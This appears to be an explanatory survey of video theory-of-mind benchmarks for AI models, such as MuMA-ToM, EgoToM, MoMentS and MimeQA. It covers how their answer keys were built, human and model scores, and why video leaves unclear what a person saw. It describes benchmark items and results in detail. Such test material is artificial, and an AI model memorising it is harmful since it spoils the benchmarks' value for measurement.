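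The program that generates the interactions tracks each person's beliefs. It gives each person a starting room, a goal, a social goal and an initial belief about where objects are, which can be true, false or completely uncertain. A planner then chooses each person's actions based on what they believe and the part of the apartment they can observe. If two people are in the same room and one is unsure where an object is, that person asks the other, who either answers honestly to help or contradicts their own belief to hinder.

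The tested models receive only the video and text, not these beliefs or observations. The dataset also includes depth images, object outlines, the true actions and the true state of the apartment, but Shi and colleagues do not list a record of what each person saw. Even such a record would not fully explain Mary's belief, because the program may have assigned that belief before the clip began.

### How people and models did on MuMA-ToM

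Shi and colleagues recruited 18 people and collected three answers to each of 90 questions. The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of models from 2024.

| | All | Belief | Belief about goal | Social goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 93.4 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 46.9 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 27.5 | 37.2 |
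| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| BIP-ALM | 33.9 | 41.2 | 30.6 | 34.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best general model, at 56.4 per cent. LLaVA did almost as well as people on questions about beliefs but little better than chance on questions about social goals. BIP-ALM, the inverse-planning system built for MMToM-QA, did no better than chance overall because it cannot represent one person helping or hindering another.

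Shi and colleagues found that most models could answer belief questions when the person was supposed to be helping, but had trouble when the person was supposed to be hindering. In one case, Jessica sends Michael to the fridge for beer. There is none in it and, according to the question, she knows what is inside. Gemini answered that she was helping because she replied to his question and didn't try to stop him going to the kitchen.

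Other errors came from misunderstanding the video. In one case, Mary sends Michael to the microwave for a carrot that isn't there. Gemini could not tell from the video whether he found one, and took Mary's quick answer as a sign that she was helping. Asking the models to reason step by step did not generally improve their scores, and GPT-4o's fell from 50.6 to 45.2 per cent.

### How LIMP works

LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) is Shi and colleagues' own method. Like BIP-ALM, it relies on inverse planning, but it represents everything in ordinary language and uses general models without fine-tuning them. It has five steps:

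1. **Describe the video.** Gemini 1.5 Pro lists what each person does and says. If it can't identify an object, its instructions are to write that the person grabs "some object" instead of guessing.
2. **Fill in the gaps.** GPT-4o extracts the actions and speech from the text and uses them to identify the missing objects. If the text is about juice, for example, "some object" probably becomes "juice".
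3. **Reconstruct the starting state.** If Alice takes a carrot from the fridge, LIMP infers that the carrot was in the fridge at the start. It ignores objects that have nothing to do with what the people do or say.
4. **Turn the options into hypotheses.** For each option, GPT-4o writes down a belief about the world, a social goal and a belief about the other person's goal.
5. **Compare the hypotheses.** GPT-4o judges how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be if the hypothesis were true.

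The last step uses this formula:

$$P(H \mid h^{T}) \propto P(H)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a^t \mid h^{t-1}, H)\;\pi(u^t \mid h^{t-1}, H)$$

$H$ is the hypothesis, and $h^{t-1}$ is the starting state together with everything that both people have done and said before step $t$. At step $t$, the person whose mind the question is about takes action $a^t$ and makes remark $u^t$. LIMP estimates each probability by prompting GPT-4o to judge whether the action or remark is likely or unlikely, then using the probability that GPT-4o assigns to "likely".

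Suppose someone puts a potato in the fridge and then tells another person it is there. The remark would be odd if the speaker were trying to hinder the other person, so it counts against that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues think this approach works because language models are better at predicting what a person with a given aim would say than at inferring the aim from what the person says.

Step 2 helps with objects that are too small to recognise or are hidden behind a hand or body. People use context in the same way. The inference can be wrong, since someone looking for juice might pick up milk. It also cannot correct an action that Gemini has invented. In one clip, Sarah sends Michael to a bathroom cabinet for wine, and he finds none. Gemini reported that he took wine from the cabinet, so LIMP inferred that the wine had been there all along and that Sarah was helping him.

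Better object identification explains just part of LIMP's advantage, since GPT-4o improved only slightly when it was given the true actions. The method also depends heavily on the language model that makes the comparisons. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at this stage, LIMP's score fell to 33.0 per cent, about chance. The smaller model seemed to lack a concept of hindering.

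LIMP keeps a single history of both people's actions, with no separate record of what each person saw. If David moves a book while Sarah is in another room, the history that GPT-4o uses to judge her behaviour still includes the move. Shi and colleagues chose this shortcut to avoid calculating what each person believes about the other's beliefs.

### SoMi-ToM

SoMi-ToM takes place in the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools and other items. A multimodal model controls each of three characters, Jack, Jane and John, who work together to make something such as a boat, a door or a stone pickaxe. All three cooperate in 20 of the 35 tasks, but in the other 15 Jane secretly tries to slow the others down.

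In the first-person test, the tested model takes the place of one character partway through a task. It receives that character's recent screenshots, the conversation so far, the game's messages about the character's own actions, and the crafting rules. It must then state which materials or tools it believes it or another character currently has.

In the third-person test, the model watches a video of the whole task after it has ended. The videos average about four and a half minutes. A person recorded them as a spectator, following whichever characters were doing or saying something important. The subtitles include the conversation and the game's messages to all three characters, so the viewer has information that each character lacks. The questions are about what the group was trying to make, who crafted a certain item first, and what a named character did.

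Fan and colleagues tested 21 people on a fifth of the questions, each of which had three possible answers. They scored 90.0 per cent in the first-person test and 93.3 per cent in the third-person test. GPT-4o was the best model on both tests when it reasoned step by step, scoring 59.5 per cent in the first-person test and 82.9 per cent in the third-person test. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 35.6 per cent in the first-person test, barely above the chance level of 33 per cent.

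The two tests differ in their questions as well as their viewpoint, so the lower first-person scores do not show that models find a first-person view harder to understand. The first-person questions depend heavily on keeping count of items. A character who has 12 planks and uses four to craft a table has eight left, but models often answered 12. They also tended to treat plans as results. If a character said he would collect three logs and later mentioned having two, models might still answer three.

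The first-person test comes closer than the other benchmarks here to giving the model a character's perceptual access, since a model in Jane's place gets much of what she has seen, heard and read. However, the test doesn't use this access to test whether the model can attribute a false belief to someone. Three experts wrote the answer key with the help of the game's inventory records. If Jack crafts a chest out of Jane's sight and doesn't mention it, the inventory includes the chest, but Jane has no reason to believe that he has one. Some cautiously worded options, such as "No more than 6 oak logs", suggest that the experts made some allowance for what a character could know.

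In the third-person test, the question about the group's aim concerns mental states. Most of the other questions, such as who crafted the first door, are about events, so a model can answer them without inferring what anyone thinks.

### MindPower

MindPower tests whether a model can use what it infers about people to help them. The model plays a household robot watching a scene. In one example, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David comes in and puts the apple in the fridge. Alice returns and walks around. The robot should work out that she is looking for the apple and thinks it is still on the table, then fetch it for her.

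The model writes an answer in six parts: what happened, what the robot believes (including what it thinks Alice believes), what it wants, what it intends, what it decides to do, and a list of actions such as opening the fridge and picking up the apple. Of the 590 examples, 390 involve correcting a false belief, and the other 200 involve an unstated goal. In one, a fire hydrant blocks a man in a wheelchair, and the robot should move the hydrant.

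Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write the stories, removed the implausible ones and acted out the rest in two simulators, VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld. The characters follow a script, so the five annotators who wrote the answer key, rather than a planner, determined what the characters see and believe. The tested model receives only the video and any dialogue.

The answer key accounts for what the robot can't see. If someone carries an object from the kitchen to the bedroom while the camera stays in the kitchen, the robot can't know where the object ended up, so the correct response is to tell the returning person that someone has moved it.

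A script can still contain errors about what a character has seen. In one sample story from the instructions for GPT-4o, Mark puts some perfume on a coffee table, then returns to the bathroom where it used to be and looks in the cabinet. If he is looking for the perfume, his behaviour makes no sense, because he moved it himself.

The researchers tested models on a fifth of the examples and compared them with nine trained participants. The belief and decision scores in the table measure how close an answer is in meaning to the annotators' answer, from 0 to 100. The action score is the percentage of the annotators' actions that appear in the answer. GPT-4o graded the consistency of each whole answer from 0 to 10, including how well it took the robot's point of view.

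| | Belief | Decision | Actions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 26.3 | 8.19 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 34.4 | 2.9 | 8.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 | 8.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on MindPower | 46.5 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 8.87 |

People did better than every model on beliefs, decisions and actions, but their own action score was only 26.3 per cent. There is often more than one way to help, and a sensible plan loses points if it differs from the annotators' plan, so GPT-4o's 2.9 per cent doesn't measure how often it would help Alice. Three other models scored zero on actions, mainly because they wrote commands such as "scan", which the robot cannot carry out. The Qwen model trained on the other four-fifths of the examples probably owes part of its lead over GPT-4o to having learned how the annotators phrase their answers.

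The false-belief task also has no true-belief controls. The person is always mistaken, so a robot could do well by assuming this, finding the object and handing it over. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can choose the right action as long as it knows where the object ended up, even if it misunderstood the start of the scene.

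## Which benchmarks use films and footage of real people?

*BDIQA* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has 19,932 questions about 3,527 animated videos. In one scene, a woman called Alice walks to the fridge to get food, but it is empty because a man called Job took the food while she was in the living room. The question is where Alice thinks the food is, and the correct answer is the fridge. As in the Sally-Anne test, a character who was out of the room when an object moved still expects it in its old place. Mao and colleagues animated the scene in VirtualHome and tracked every character and object, so a program could produce the answer key. People got 84.23 per cent of a sample right, after experts had relabelled questions on which people did badly.

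When a benchmark uses footage of real people, somebody has to watch the recording, or read a description of it, and decide what each person saw and believed, because no program holds a record of their positions, goals or perceptions. The answer key is then an interpretation, so it matters whether other observers agree with it.

Five benchmarks use real footage or films: *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025), *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026), *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), *MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) and Social-IQ 2.0, which Alex Wilf and colleagues released in 2023.

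| Benchmark | Footage | Source of the answer key | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoToM | 785 first-person clips of everyday activities | GPT-4-Turbo, working from written narrations, with checks by the researchers | 1,039 |
| MovieGraph-ToM | Still frames and scripts from 30 feature films | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with checks by other models and experts | About 65,000 |
| MoMentS | 168 short films | Annotators who watched the films | 2,335 |
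| Social-IQ 2.0 | 1,403 YouTube clips | Annotators | 8,076 |
| MimeQA | 101 mime videos from YouTube | Annotators | 806 |

### How EgoToM's questions came about

EgoToM's clips come from Ego4D, a large collection of recordings from cameras that people wore on their heads. Such a camera films roughly what is in front of the wearer, although it does not show where their eyes are pointing. Other people then watched the recordings and wrote short, timed descriptions, such as "C picks a pair of scissors", where C is the camera wearer. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, at Meta, turned these narrations into questions about C's goal, C's belief and C's next actions at a chosen moment:

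1. **Correct answers.** GPT-4-Turbo read the narrations for a whole five-minute clip, including what happened after the chosen moment. It wrote down C's goal, the next three actions and the belief that led to them.
2. **Wrong answers.** GPT-4-Turbo received the correct answers and the narrations up to the chosen moment, but no later ones, and invented plausible alternatives. The wrong beliefs and actions had to suit C's real goal.
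3. **Automatic checks.** A program removed questions whose options were too similar in meaning or gave the answer away by their length. It also removed questions that GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 3.1 405B could answer three times out of three with no information about the clip.
4. **Human checks.** The researchers watched the remaining clips. They kept a question if a viewer could infer the correct answer from the video up to the chosen moment, and if none of the wrong answers was partly right.

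This left 351 questions about goals, with three options each, and 334 about beliefs and 354 about actions, with four.

The example in the instructions to GPT-4-Turbo shows how much interpretation goes into assigning a belief. C picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle. The sample answer is that C believes the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. That would explain the trimming, but so would a belief that the thread was frayed or too long. Nobody asked C, so the answer key contains the belief that a language model selected as the best explanation of what C did next.

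Some answers marked wrong may therefore also be true of the wearer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person can hold several beliefs at once, and that sorting them into true and false from one sequence of actions is sometimes too rigid. They suggest also using the benchmark to compare a model's choices with the spread of people's choices.

The answer can depend on what the camera wearer noticed. Li and colleagues describe a clip in which the wearer, C, is working on a lawn mower and has already checked its oil tank. A viewer who remembers this can rule out the option that C thinks the oil is low. But the viewer has to assume that C read the level correctly and found enough oil. C's later behaviour suggests this, though the check alone doesn't establish it.

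### How people and models did on EgoToM

Four Meta employees who knew nothing about the project answered 225 of the questions. They correctly answered nearly 90 per cent of the questions about goals, 70 per cent of those about beliefs and 77 per cent of those about actions. Most models scored above 80 per cent on goals if they had enough context, but even the best scored only a little over 50 per cent on beliefs and actions. This is partly because the answer options for goals differ more from one another. A viewer can often tell from the scene that C is harvesting wheat, but the wrong options for beliefs and actions all fit that harvest too.

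People saw either the last 5 seconds before the chosen moment or the last 30, and the longer clip hardly helped them. Li and colleagues say one possible reason for the good scores on actions is that the narrators' timings are imprecise, so the last few frames sometimes show the next action beginning. Someone who sees C's hand move towards the scissors can predict that C will pick them up without inferring a belief. Seeing this could also help with the belief question, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the belief and action options in matching pairs. Models did tend to get both questions right or both wrong.

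The researchers also gave some models the written narrations instead of video. Models did at least as well with the narrations when they had plenty of context, but when they had very little, they did noticeably better with a few frames than with a few lines of text. In one clip, the narration left out the moment when C reached for the scissors, so a model with only the text lacked the best clue.

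### Training a model on the questions

Training has since sharply raised scores on EgoToM. *Reality vs Counterfactual* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) split the benchmark into 872 training questions and 150 test questions, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. In GRPO, the standard version of the paper's method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

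Hou and colleagues worried that the model would learn to answer from one telling action instead of following the sequence. They therefore also gave it each clip with the frames shuffled. Correct answers to the unshuffled clip earned a bonus when

$$p > \mu\,\tilde p$$

where $p$ is the proportion of correct answers with the frames in order, $\tilde p$ is the proportion with the frames shuffled, and $\mu$ sets how strict the comparison is. They call this contrastive reinforcement learning.

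| | Belief | Goal | Next action | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 56.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 54.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 46.0 | 84.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 98.0 | 76.0 | 82.7 |
| After contrastive reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 62.0 | 90.0 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| People | 78.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |

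Nearly all of the improvement came from standard reinforcement learning. The contrastive bonus added two percentage points, or three questions out of 150. The bonus was also easier to earn than its purpose suggests, because Hou and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.8 in the main version. If the model answered correctly five times out of eight with the frames in order and six times out of eight with them shuffled, it would still earn the bonus.

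The trained model improved much less on EgoTaskQA, another first-person benchmark, where its score on 120 questions rose from 51.7 to 57.5 per cent, a gain of seven questions. It may have learned something specific to EgoToM, such as a difference between the correct and wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the correct ones using information about what happened next and made up the wrong ones. However, supervised fine-tuning on the same questions barely helped, so any such pattern can't be very easy to learn. Testing the trained model without the video would show how much it relies on the wording. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach on EgoToM, using video alone. The method, VisionToM, adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers.

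### MovieGraph-ToM's map of mental states

Films have an advantage over everyday footage because what a character notices may be written in the script. Wei and colleagues took 30 feature films from the MovieNet collection and matched each part of the script to still frames from the same scene. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate a draft graph for each film. The graph links characters to events through their mental states, such as a character's belief that an event took place, and links events to one another by cause and effect. At least two other language models checked each proposed link. If they disagreed, the link went to a human expert or to a model trained on experts' decisions. About 48,000 of the 103,000 proposed mental states passed the checks.

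The graph provides the answer key for about 65,000 questions. The questions come in chains, in which a first question leads to others about reasons or consequences. A typical question has the form "Why did Character A believe X?", and the answer may be that A saw or overheard something. The tested model receives the relevant part of the script but not the graph. For questions that involve images, it also gets up to five still frames, so it doesn't have to find the important moment or follow any movement.

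Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 92.0 per cent, but it had also proposed the graph, so it may have benefited from questions based on its own interpretations. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, scored 87.8 per cent, so most of the questions probably don't need the pictures. Scores fell on questions that allow more than one correct option, where Gemini got 70.8 per cent and GPT-4o mini fell from 93.8 to 35.4. Wei and colleagues attribute this to models being easily misled by plausible wrong options. Part of the drop may come from the format, because finding every correct option is harder than finding one.

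### MoMentS and its wrong answers

For MoMentS, people watched the films and wrote the questions themselves. The 168 short films come from the YouTube channel Omeleto and average about 15 minutes. The questions cover seven categories from a classification that psychologists use: knowledge, emotions, desires, beliefs, intentions, percepts (what a character can see, hear or otherwise sense) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm and lies. (*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the same seven, but it uses written stories with computer-generated still pictures, so it is not a video benchmark.)

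The questions about percepts deal directly with what a character noticed. One asks why a woman with long hair didn't protect herself from a man, and the correct answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him. Questions about knowledge can also depend on what a character noticed. In one, a soldier is interested in a boy's bottle because he doesn't know what is inside and wants to find out. In the preprint, Villa-Cueva and colleagues count 316 questions about percepts and 329 about knowledge, with some questions in more than one category.

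Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the wrong ones caused the most trouble. In a first trial, models that received only the question and the options chose correctly 55 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Neither asking annotators to write better wrong answers nor having the researchers rewrite them solved the problem.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues therefore used a language model to check the questions during writing. Sixteen annotators, most of them psychology or social science students, each specialised in two or three categories. They spent one week writing questions and the next writing wrong answers for one another's questions. After an annotator entered a set of wrong answers, GPT-4o or its smaller version answered the question six times without the film, with the options in a different order each time. If it chose correctly five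 or six times, the software flagged the set as too easy to guess.

This lowered the scores without any context to between 35 and 40 per cent, which is a large improvement but still well above chance. The test only flags a set if a model answers correctly almost every time without context, so a set can pass even when the model gets four out of six right.

A single annotator wrote the correct answer to each question, and colleagues and researchers reviewed it. To see whether other people would agree, Villa-Cueva and colleagues had three people answer 100 of the questions. They scored 87, 85 and 87 per cent, and the majority choice was correct 91 per cent of the time. The three agreed with one another on 80 per cent of their answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.733, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. People therefore mostly share the annotators' interpretations.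 There is no separate figure for percepts, so it is unclear whether people agree as much about what a character saw.

### What video adds to the transcript

Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested models with the dialogue transcript alone and with the transcript plus 64 frames of video. They ran both tests with only the relevant scene, which averages 42 seconds, and with everything from the start of the film, which averages about six and a half minutes. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the models.

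| Model | Scene: transcript | Scene: transcript and video | Film so far: transcript | Film so far: transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 62.1 | 67.7 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.2 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.8 | 56.2 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.6 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.4 | 44.3 | 41.3 | 38.1 |

When models received only the relevant scene, video raised every model's score by 3 to 10 points. When they received the whole film up to that point, video usually helped less, and it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score. One likely reason is that the frames were farther apart. Sixty-four frames from a 42-second scene are less than a second apart, but 64 frames from six and a half minutes are about six seconds apart, so a glance can easily fall between two of them. However, increasing the number of frames to 96 did not consistently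 improve scores.

LLaVA-Video-7B scored 40.1 per cent on this benchmark with only the question and options, 45.6 per cent when it also had the transcript of the scene, and 52.0 per cent when the video was added. The last score was 27 points above chance. About 15 of those points came from the question and options, 5.5 from the transcript and 6.4 from the video.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of what they see. Alternatively, the dialogue may be enough to answer many of the questions. The human judges always had the full video and sound, so nobody knows how much worse people would do with only the transcript.

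The transcripts were also poor. Villa-Cueva and colleagues report in the preprint that, in a check on 50 films, the software got about one word in five wrong. For 36 per cent of the time that someone was speaking, it either missed the speech or assigned it to the wrong person. This matters for questions about knowledge, because a reader who doesn't know who said something can't tell who already knew it. Some of the benefit of video may come from seeing who is talking.

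Percepts and beliefs were the hardest categories for the smaller models. Among models that take video but not sound, adding video raised accuracy by 4.4 points on percepts, compared with 6.4 on emotions and 6.2 on knowledge. One might expect video to help more with percepts, since a camera can show whether a man was behind a woman and dialogue rarely mentions it.

### Social-IQ 2.0 and ToMLoc

Guessing is a bigger problem in Social-IQ 2.0, whose clips last up to a minute and show people in everyday and scripted situations. Each of its 8,076 questions has four options. Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave four models only the questions and options from its development set, and the models scored between 51 and 56 per cent.

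Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Theory of Mind's Eye*, trained Video-ChatGPT on Social-IQ 2.0, and it scored 39.6 per cent. The score rose to 47.2 per cent when they trained it to find the part of a video that answers a question, which they took as a sign of better theory of mind. Newer models score higher than that without being given the video, so the improvement may not show better theory of mind.

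Chen and colleagues call the search task ToMLoc, short for theory-of-mind localisation. They illustrate why it matters with a scene from a Harry Potter film in which Arthur Weasley starts to scold the boys for taking his flying car. The question is how the boys react, and the correct answer is that they look knowingly at each other and then down, pretending to be embarrassed. They have just seen Arthur's wife Molly hit him on the arm, so they know he is scolding them only because she wants him to. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody could answer without the frame in which the boys see this. However, someone who had only seen the boys' faces could probably rule out the other options, which are that they get defensive, burst into tears or run outside. A viewer does need the frame to understand why the embarrassment is pretended.

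ToMLoc tests whether a model can find the clip that a question is about, not whether it can find that frame. Social-IQ 2.0 has no timings, and Chen and colleagues could not afford to have people add them, so they joined several unrelated clips into one long video and counted an answer as correct if the model picked the right clip. If a question mentions a man who says "I used to", the model has to choose the *Mrs. Doubtfire* clip over ones from *The Big Bang Theory* and *Harry Potter*. It can do this by matching the people and the setting, without working out what anyone knew or when they learned it. The best method scored 78.0 per cent.

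### MimeQA

Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues built a benchmark from mime, which has no dialogue and few real objects. They collected 221 videos from YouTube, about eight hours in all, and annotators discarded 120 that had no plot, were too hard to follow or relied on words, such as song lyrics. The remaining 101 videos come with 806 questions, which range from what a performer is pretending to hold to what the characters believe and want.

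The questions are open-ended, and GPT-4o decides whether a model's answer means the same as the annotator's. On a sample of 352 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader 92.0 per cent of the time. To check the answer key, a second person watched each video, answered the questions and compared their answers with the annotator's. The answers matched 97.58 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues removed the questions where they differed. These verifiers decided for themselves whether two answers matched, so they may have been lenient. In the main test, people scored 86.0 per cent.

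| | With video, all questions | Without video, all questions | With video, imagined objects and activities | With video, theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0 | – | 89.8 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 15.5 | 28.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 45.3 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 7.3 | 41.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 32.0 |

Open models such as VideoLLaMA3 and InternVL2.5 did little better with the video than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained from the video but still scored far below people. Both did much better on questions about theory of mind than on questions about what the performer was holding or doing. This doesn't mean that they understood minds better than objects, because questions about a whole video tend to include more of the plot. Without the video, Gemini answered 32.0 per cent of the theory-of-mind questions correctly, compared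 with 4.4 per cent of those about imagined objects and activities.

In one video, a girl throws an imaginary firecracker, and a boy walks in without noticing it and is injured. Asked why the boy ends up lying on the ground, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that a flower pot had fallen on his head. It lost the point because it misidentified the object, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have worked out what the boy had failed to notice. Mistakes about imagined objects made up 40.2 per cent of the model's errors in a sample of 20 videos, more than any other kind.

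In another video, a man mimes lifting two children onto his shoulders and then juggling them. Li and colleagues first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro only what happened after he raised his hands, and it answered that he was swinging on a trapeze. When they mentioned the two children in the question, it correctly answered that he juggled them.

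## Why does video leave open what a person saw?

When Emily walks past the wine glass in MMToM-QA, a viewer can conclude that she doesn't want it only if she saw it. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the example of a plate to argue that it is impossible to tell from the video alone whether a person truly "saw" an object. A model's score may then depend on the quality of the perceptual information it received, and the model may get questions right or wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. They built the GridToM benchmark to avoid this problem.

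They wrongly describe MMToM-QA as real-world data. Its videos are simulated, so a record of what each person saw exists, but viewers aren't given it.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The camera usually doesn't share the person's viewpoint, so it shows some things the person can't see and misses others that they can. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two characters in an apartment. One has seen four books, and the other has seen only two of them. When the second character asks for "the book on the table", a viewer who has watched from the first character's viewpoint has to work out which books the second one knows about.

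Objects can also be hidden from the camera or too small to make out. SpatialToM's videos are 640 by 480 pixels. If the frame covers 60 degrees from top to bottom, a 20-centimetre wine glass four metres away is about 21 pixels tall, and its stem is about one pixel wide. Someone standing in the same spot would see it much more clearly.

The person's eyes would be about one pixel high at that distance, and the person often has their back to the camera. A viewer therefore has to rely on the direction of the head or body. That narrows down where the person is looking, but people can look well to one side without turning their heads.

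A person may face an object without noticing it. In *Gorillas in Our Midst*, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked across the scene. Nearly half of the viewers didn't notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People watching the team in black noticed the gorilla, which was also black, more often than people watching the team in white. So someone looking for a wine glass is probably more likely to notice one than someone looking for a cupcake.

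### Head-mounted cameras and eye tracking

A head-mounted camera, like those that recorded the clips in EgoToM, removes much of the first problem. If the wearer turns away from the kitchen counter, the counter leaves the picture.

The picture still shows only a field of view. It may contain dozens of objects, but the wearer can see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. This area may not be at the centre of the picture, because people move their eyes as well as their heads. Someone chopping an onion may look down at it while the camera points at the wall behind the chopping board.

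Eye tracking can supply the missing gaze direction. A small camera films the wearer's eye, usually under infrared light. The wearer first looks at a few known points so that the software can map pupil positions to points in the scene. It can then mark where the wearer is looking on each frame. An error of one degree is about 3.5 centimetres at two metres, so the software could usually distinguish a look at a wine glass from a look at a bowl farther along the table, but it might not distinguish between two adjacent glasses.

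Li, Veerabadran and colleagues tested models on EgoToM without giving them gaze data, although it would help with some questions. In the lawn mower clip, for example, gaze data could show whether the wearer looked at the oil level when they checked the tank, but not what they concluded.

People can also look at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and added a picture of a gorilla to one scan. Twenty radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. Emily probably didn't notice the wine glass if her gaze never came near it, but she could have looked straight at it and still missed it.

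### How many frames a model receives

A model may not receive the moment that matters. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V eight frames from each video, while LLaVA got six, InstructBLIP got 16 and Video-LLaMA 2 got 30. The average video has 1,462 frames, so eight evenly spaced frames are about 180 frames apart. The person performs an action about every 40 frames, so four or five actions go by for each frame GPT-4V receives. If Emily takes 40 frames to walk past the wine glass, the chance that any of the eight frames shows her doing it is about one in five.

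The text doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out what Emily walks past, just as it does with Charles and the fridge.

Other benchmarks also use sampled frames. Shi and colleagues gave models that couldn't take video every twentieth frame of MuMA-ToM, or about 18 frames for an average clip. EgoToM always includes the last frame before the question and spaces the rest evenly, so longer stretches of video have bigger gaps between frames, as with MoMentS. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues point out that choosing the important frames is part of the inference problem. To pick out the moment when Emily passes the table, a model must already treat the glass as possibly relevant to her goal.

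GridToM's videos are much shorter, at about 40 frames. Li, Liu and colleagues gave models seven frames from each, including four they had chosen as key frames. This makes a model less likely to miss something important, but it also means the model doesn't have to find all the important moments itself.

Giving a model more frames doesn't necessarily improve its answers. In EgoToM, one version of VideoLLaMA2 did no better with 16 frames than with eight. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on SpatialToM with full videos and with videos sampled at two, one and half a frame per second. On questions about what another character had seen and still remembered, it scored 60 per cent every time. On questions that required matching objects across two characters' separate explorations, it scored 50 per cent with the full video or two frames per second, and 35 per cent at the two lower rates. Each type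 had only 20 questions, so that drop amounts to three questions. Still, the results suggest that missing frames are not the main reason this model makes mistakes about what someone knows.

### MMToM-QA's observation rule

A simulator needs an observation rule, which determines what a simulated person perceives. In MMToM-QA, the person can observe all objects in the same room except those inside closed containers.

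The rule doesn't depend on which way the person is facing, how far away the object is or whether furniture is in the way. As soon as Emily enters the kitchen, the simulator counts her as having seen everything on the tables, including anything behind her. She can't see into the fridge until she opens it. If she looks into the living room from the doorway, the simulator doesn't count her as having seen what is on the sofa.

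Some methods for written stories make the same assumption. *Perceptions to Beliefs* introduced PercepToM, a method that first has a language model list who perceived each event. *PICTURE* (2026) prints a PercepToM prompt that tells the model to assume that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere. This is reasonable for a short story with no information about where anyone is looking, but a video may show that a character has their back turned.

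Suppose a clip shows Emily entering the kitchen with the table and the wine glass behind her. She opens two cabinets, finds nothing she wants and heads for a third. The question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass, and the text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. According to the observation rule, she saw the glass when she came in. If she had wanted it, the planner would have made her take it, so the ideal observer rules it out and the keyed answer is "cupcake".

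A careful viewer could reasonably disagree, because Emily had her back to the table and may not know that the glass is there. People also keep wine glasses in kitchen cabinets more often than cupcakes, so she seems more likely to be searching for a glass. The scoring would give the point to a viewer who ignored which way Emily was facing, but not to this one.

This is an invented variation. Jin and colleagues say that Emily can see the glass in the first frame of the clip they describe. The rule is also less of a problem when the person opens a container and looks inside. James's fridge contains only two apples, and Mary's cabinet contains only a bag of chips, so the contents would not be easy to overlook. The living-room cabinet that James approaches next contains 13 objects, so he could more easily miss one if he opened it.

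### How much a small doubt matters

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from MMToM-QA. Suppose someone walks past a wine glass without taking it. Let $s$ be the probability that they saw it. Assume that a person who wants the glass and sees it still leaves it 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because they plan to come back for it. A person who doesn't see it, or doesn't want it, always leaves it.

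If the person wants the glass, the probability that they leave it is

$$0.05s + (1-s) = 1 - 0.95s$$

If they don't want it, the probability is 1. Starting from even odds, the odds against the glass being their goal are therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-0.95s}$$

| Probability that they saw the glass ($s$) | Odds against the glass being the goal | Probability that they want something else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
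| 0.95 | 10.3 to 1 | 91% |
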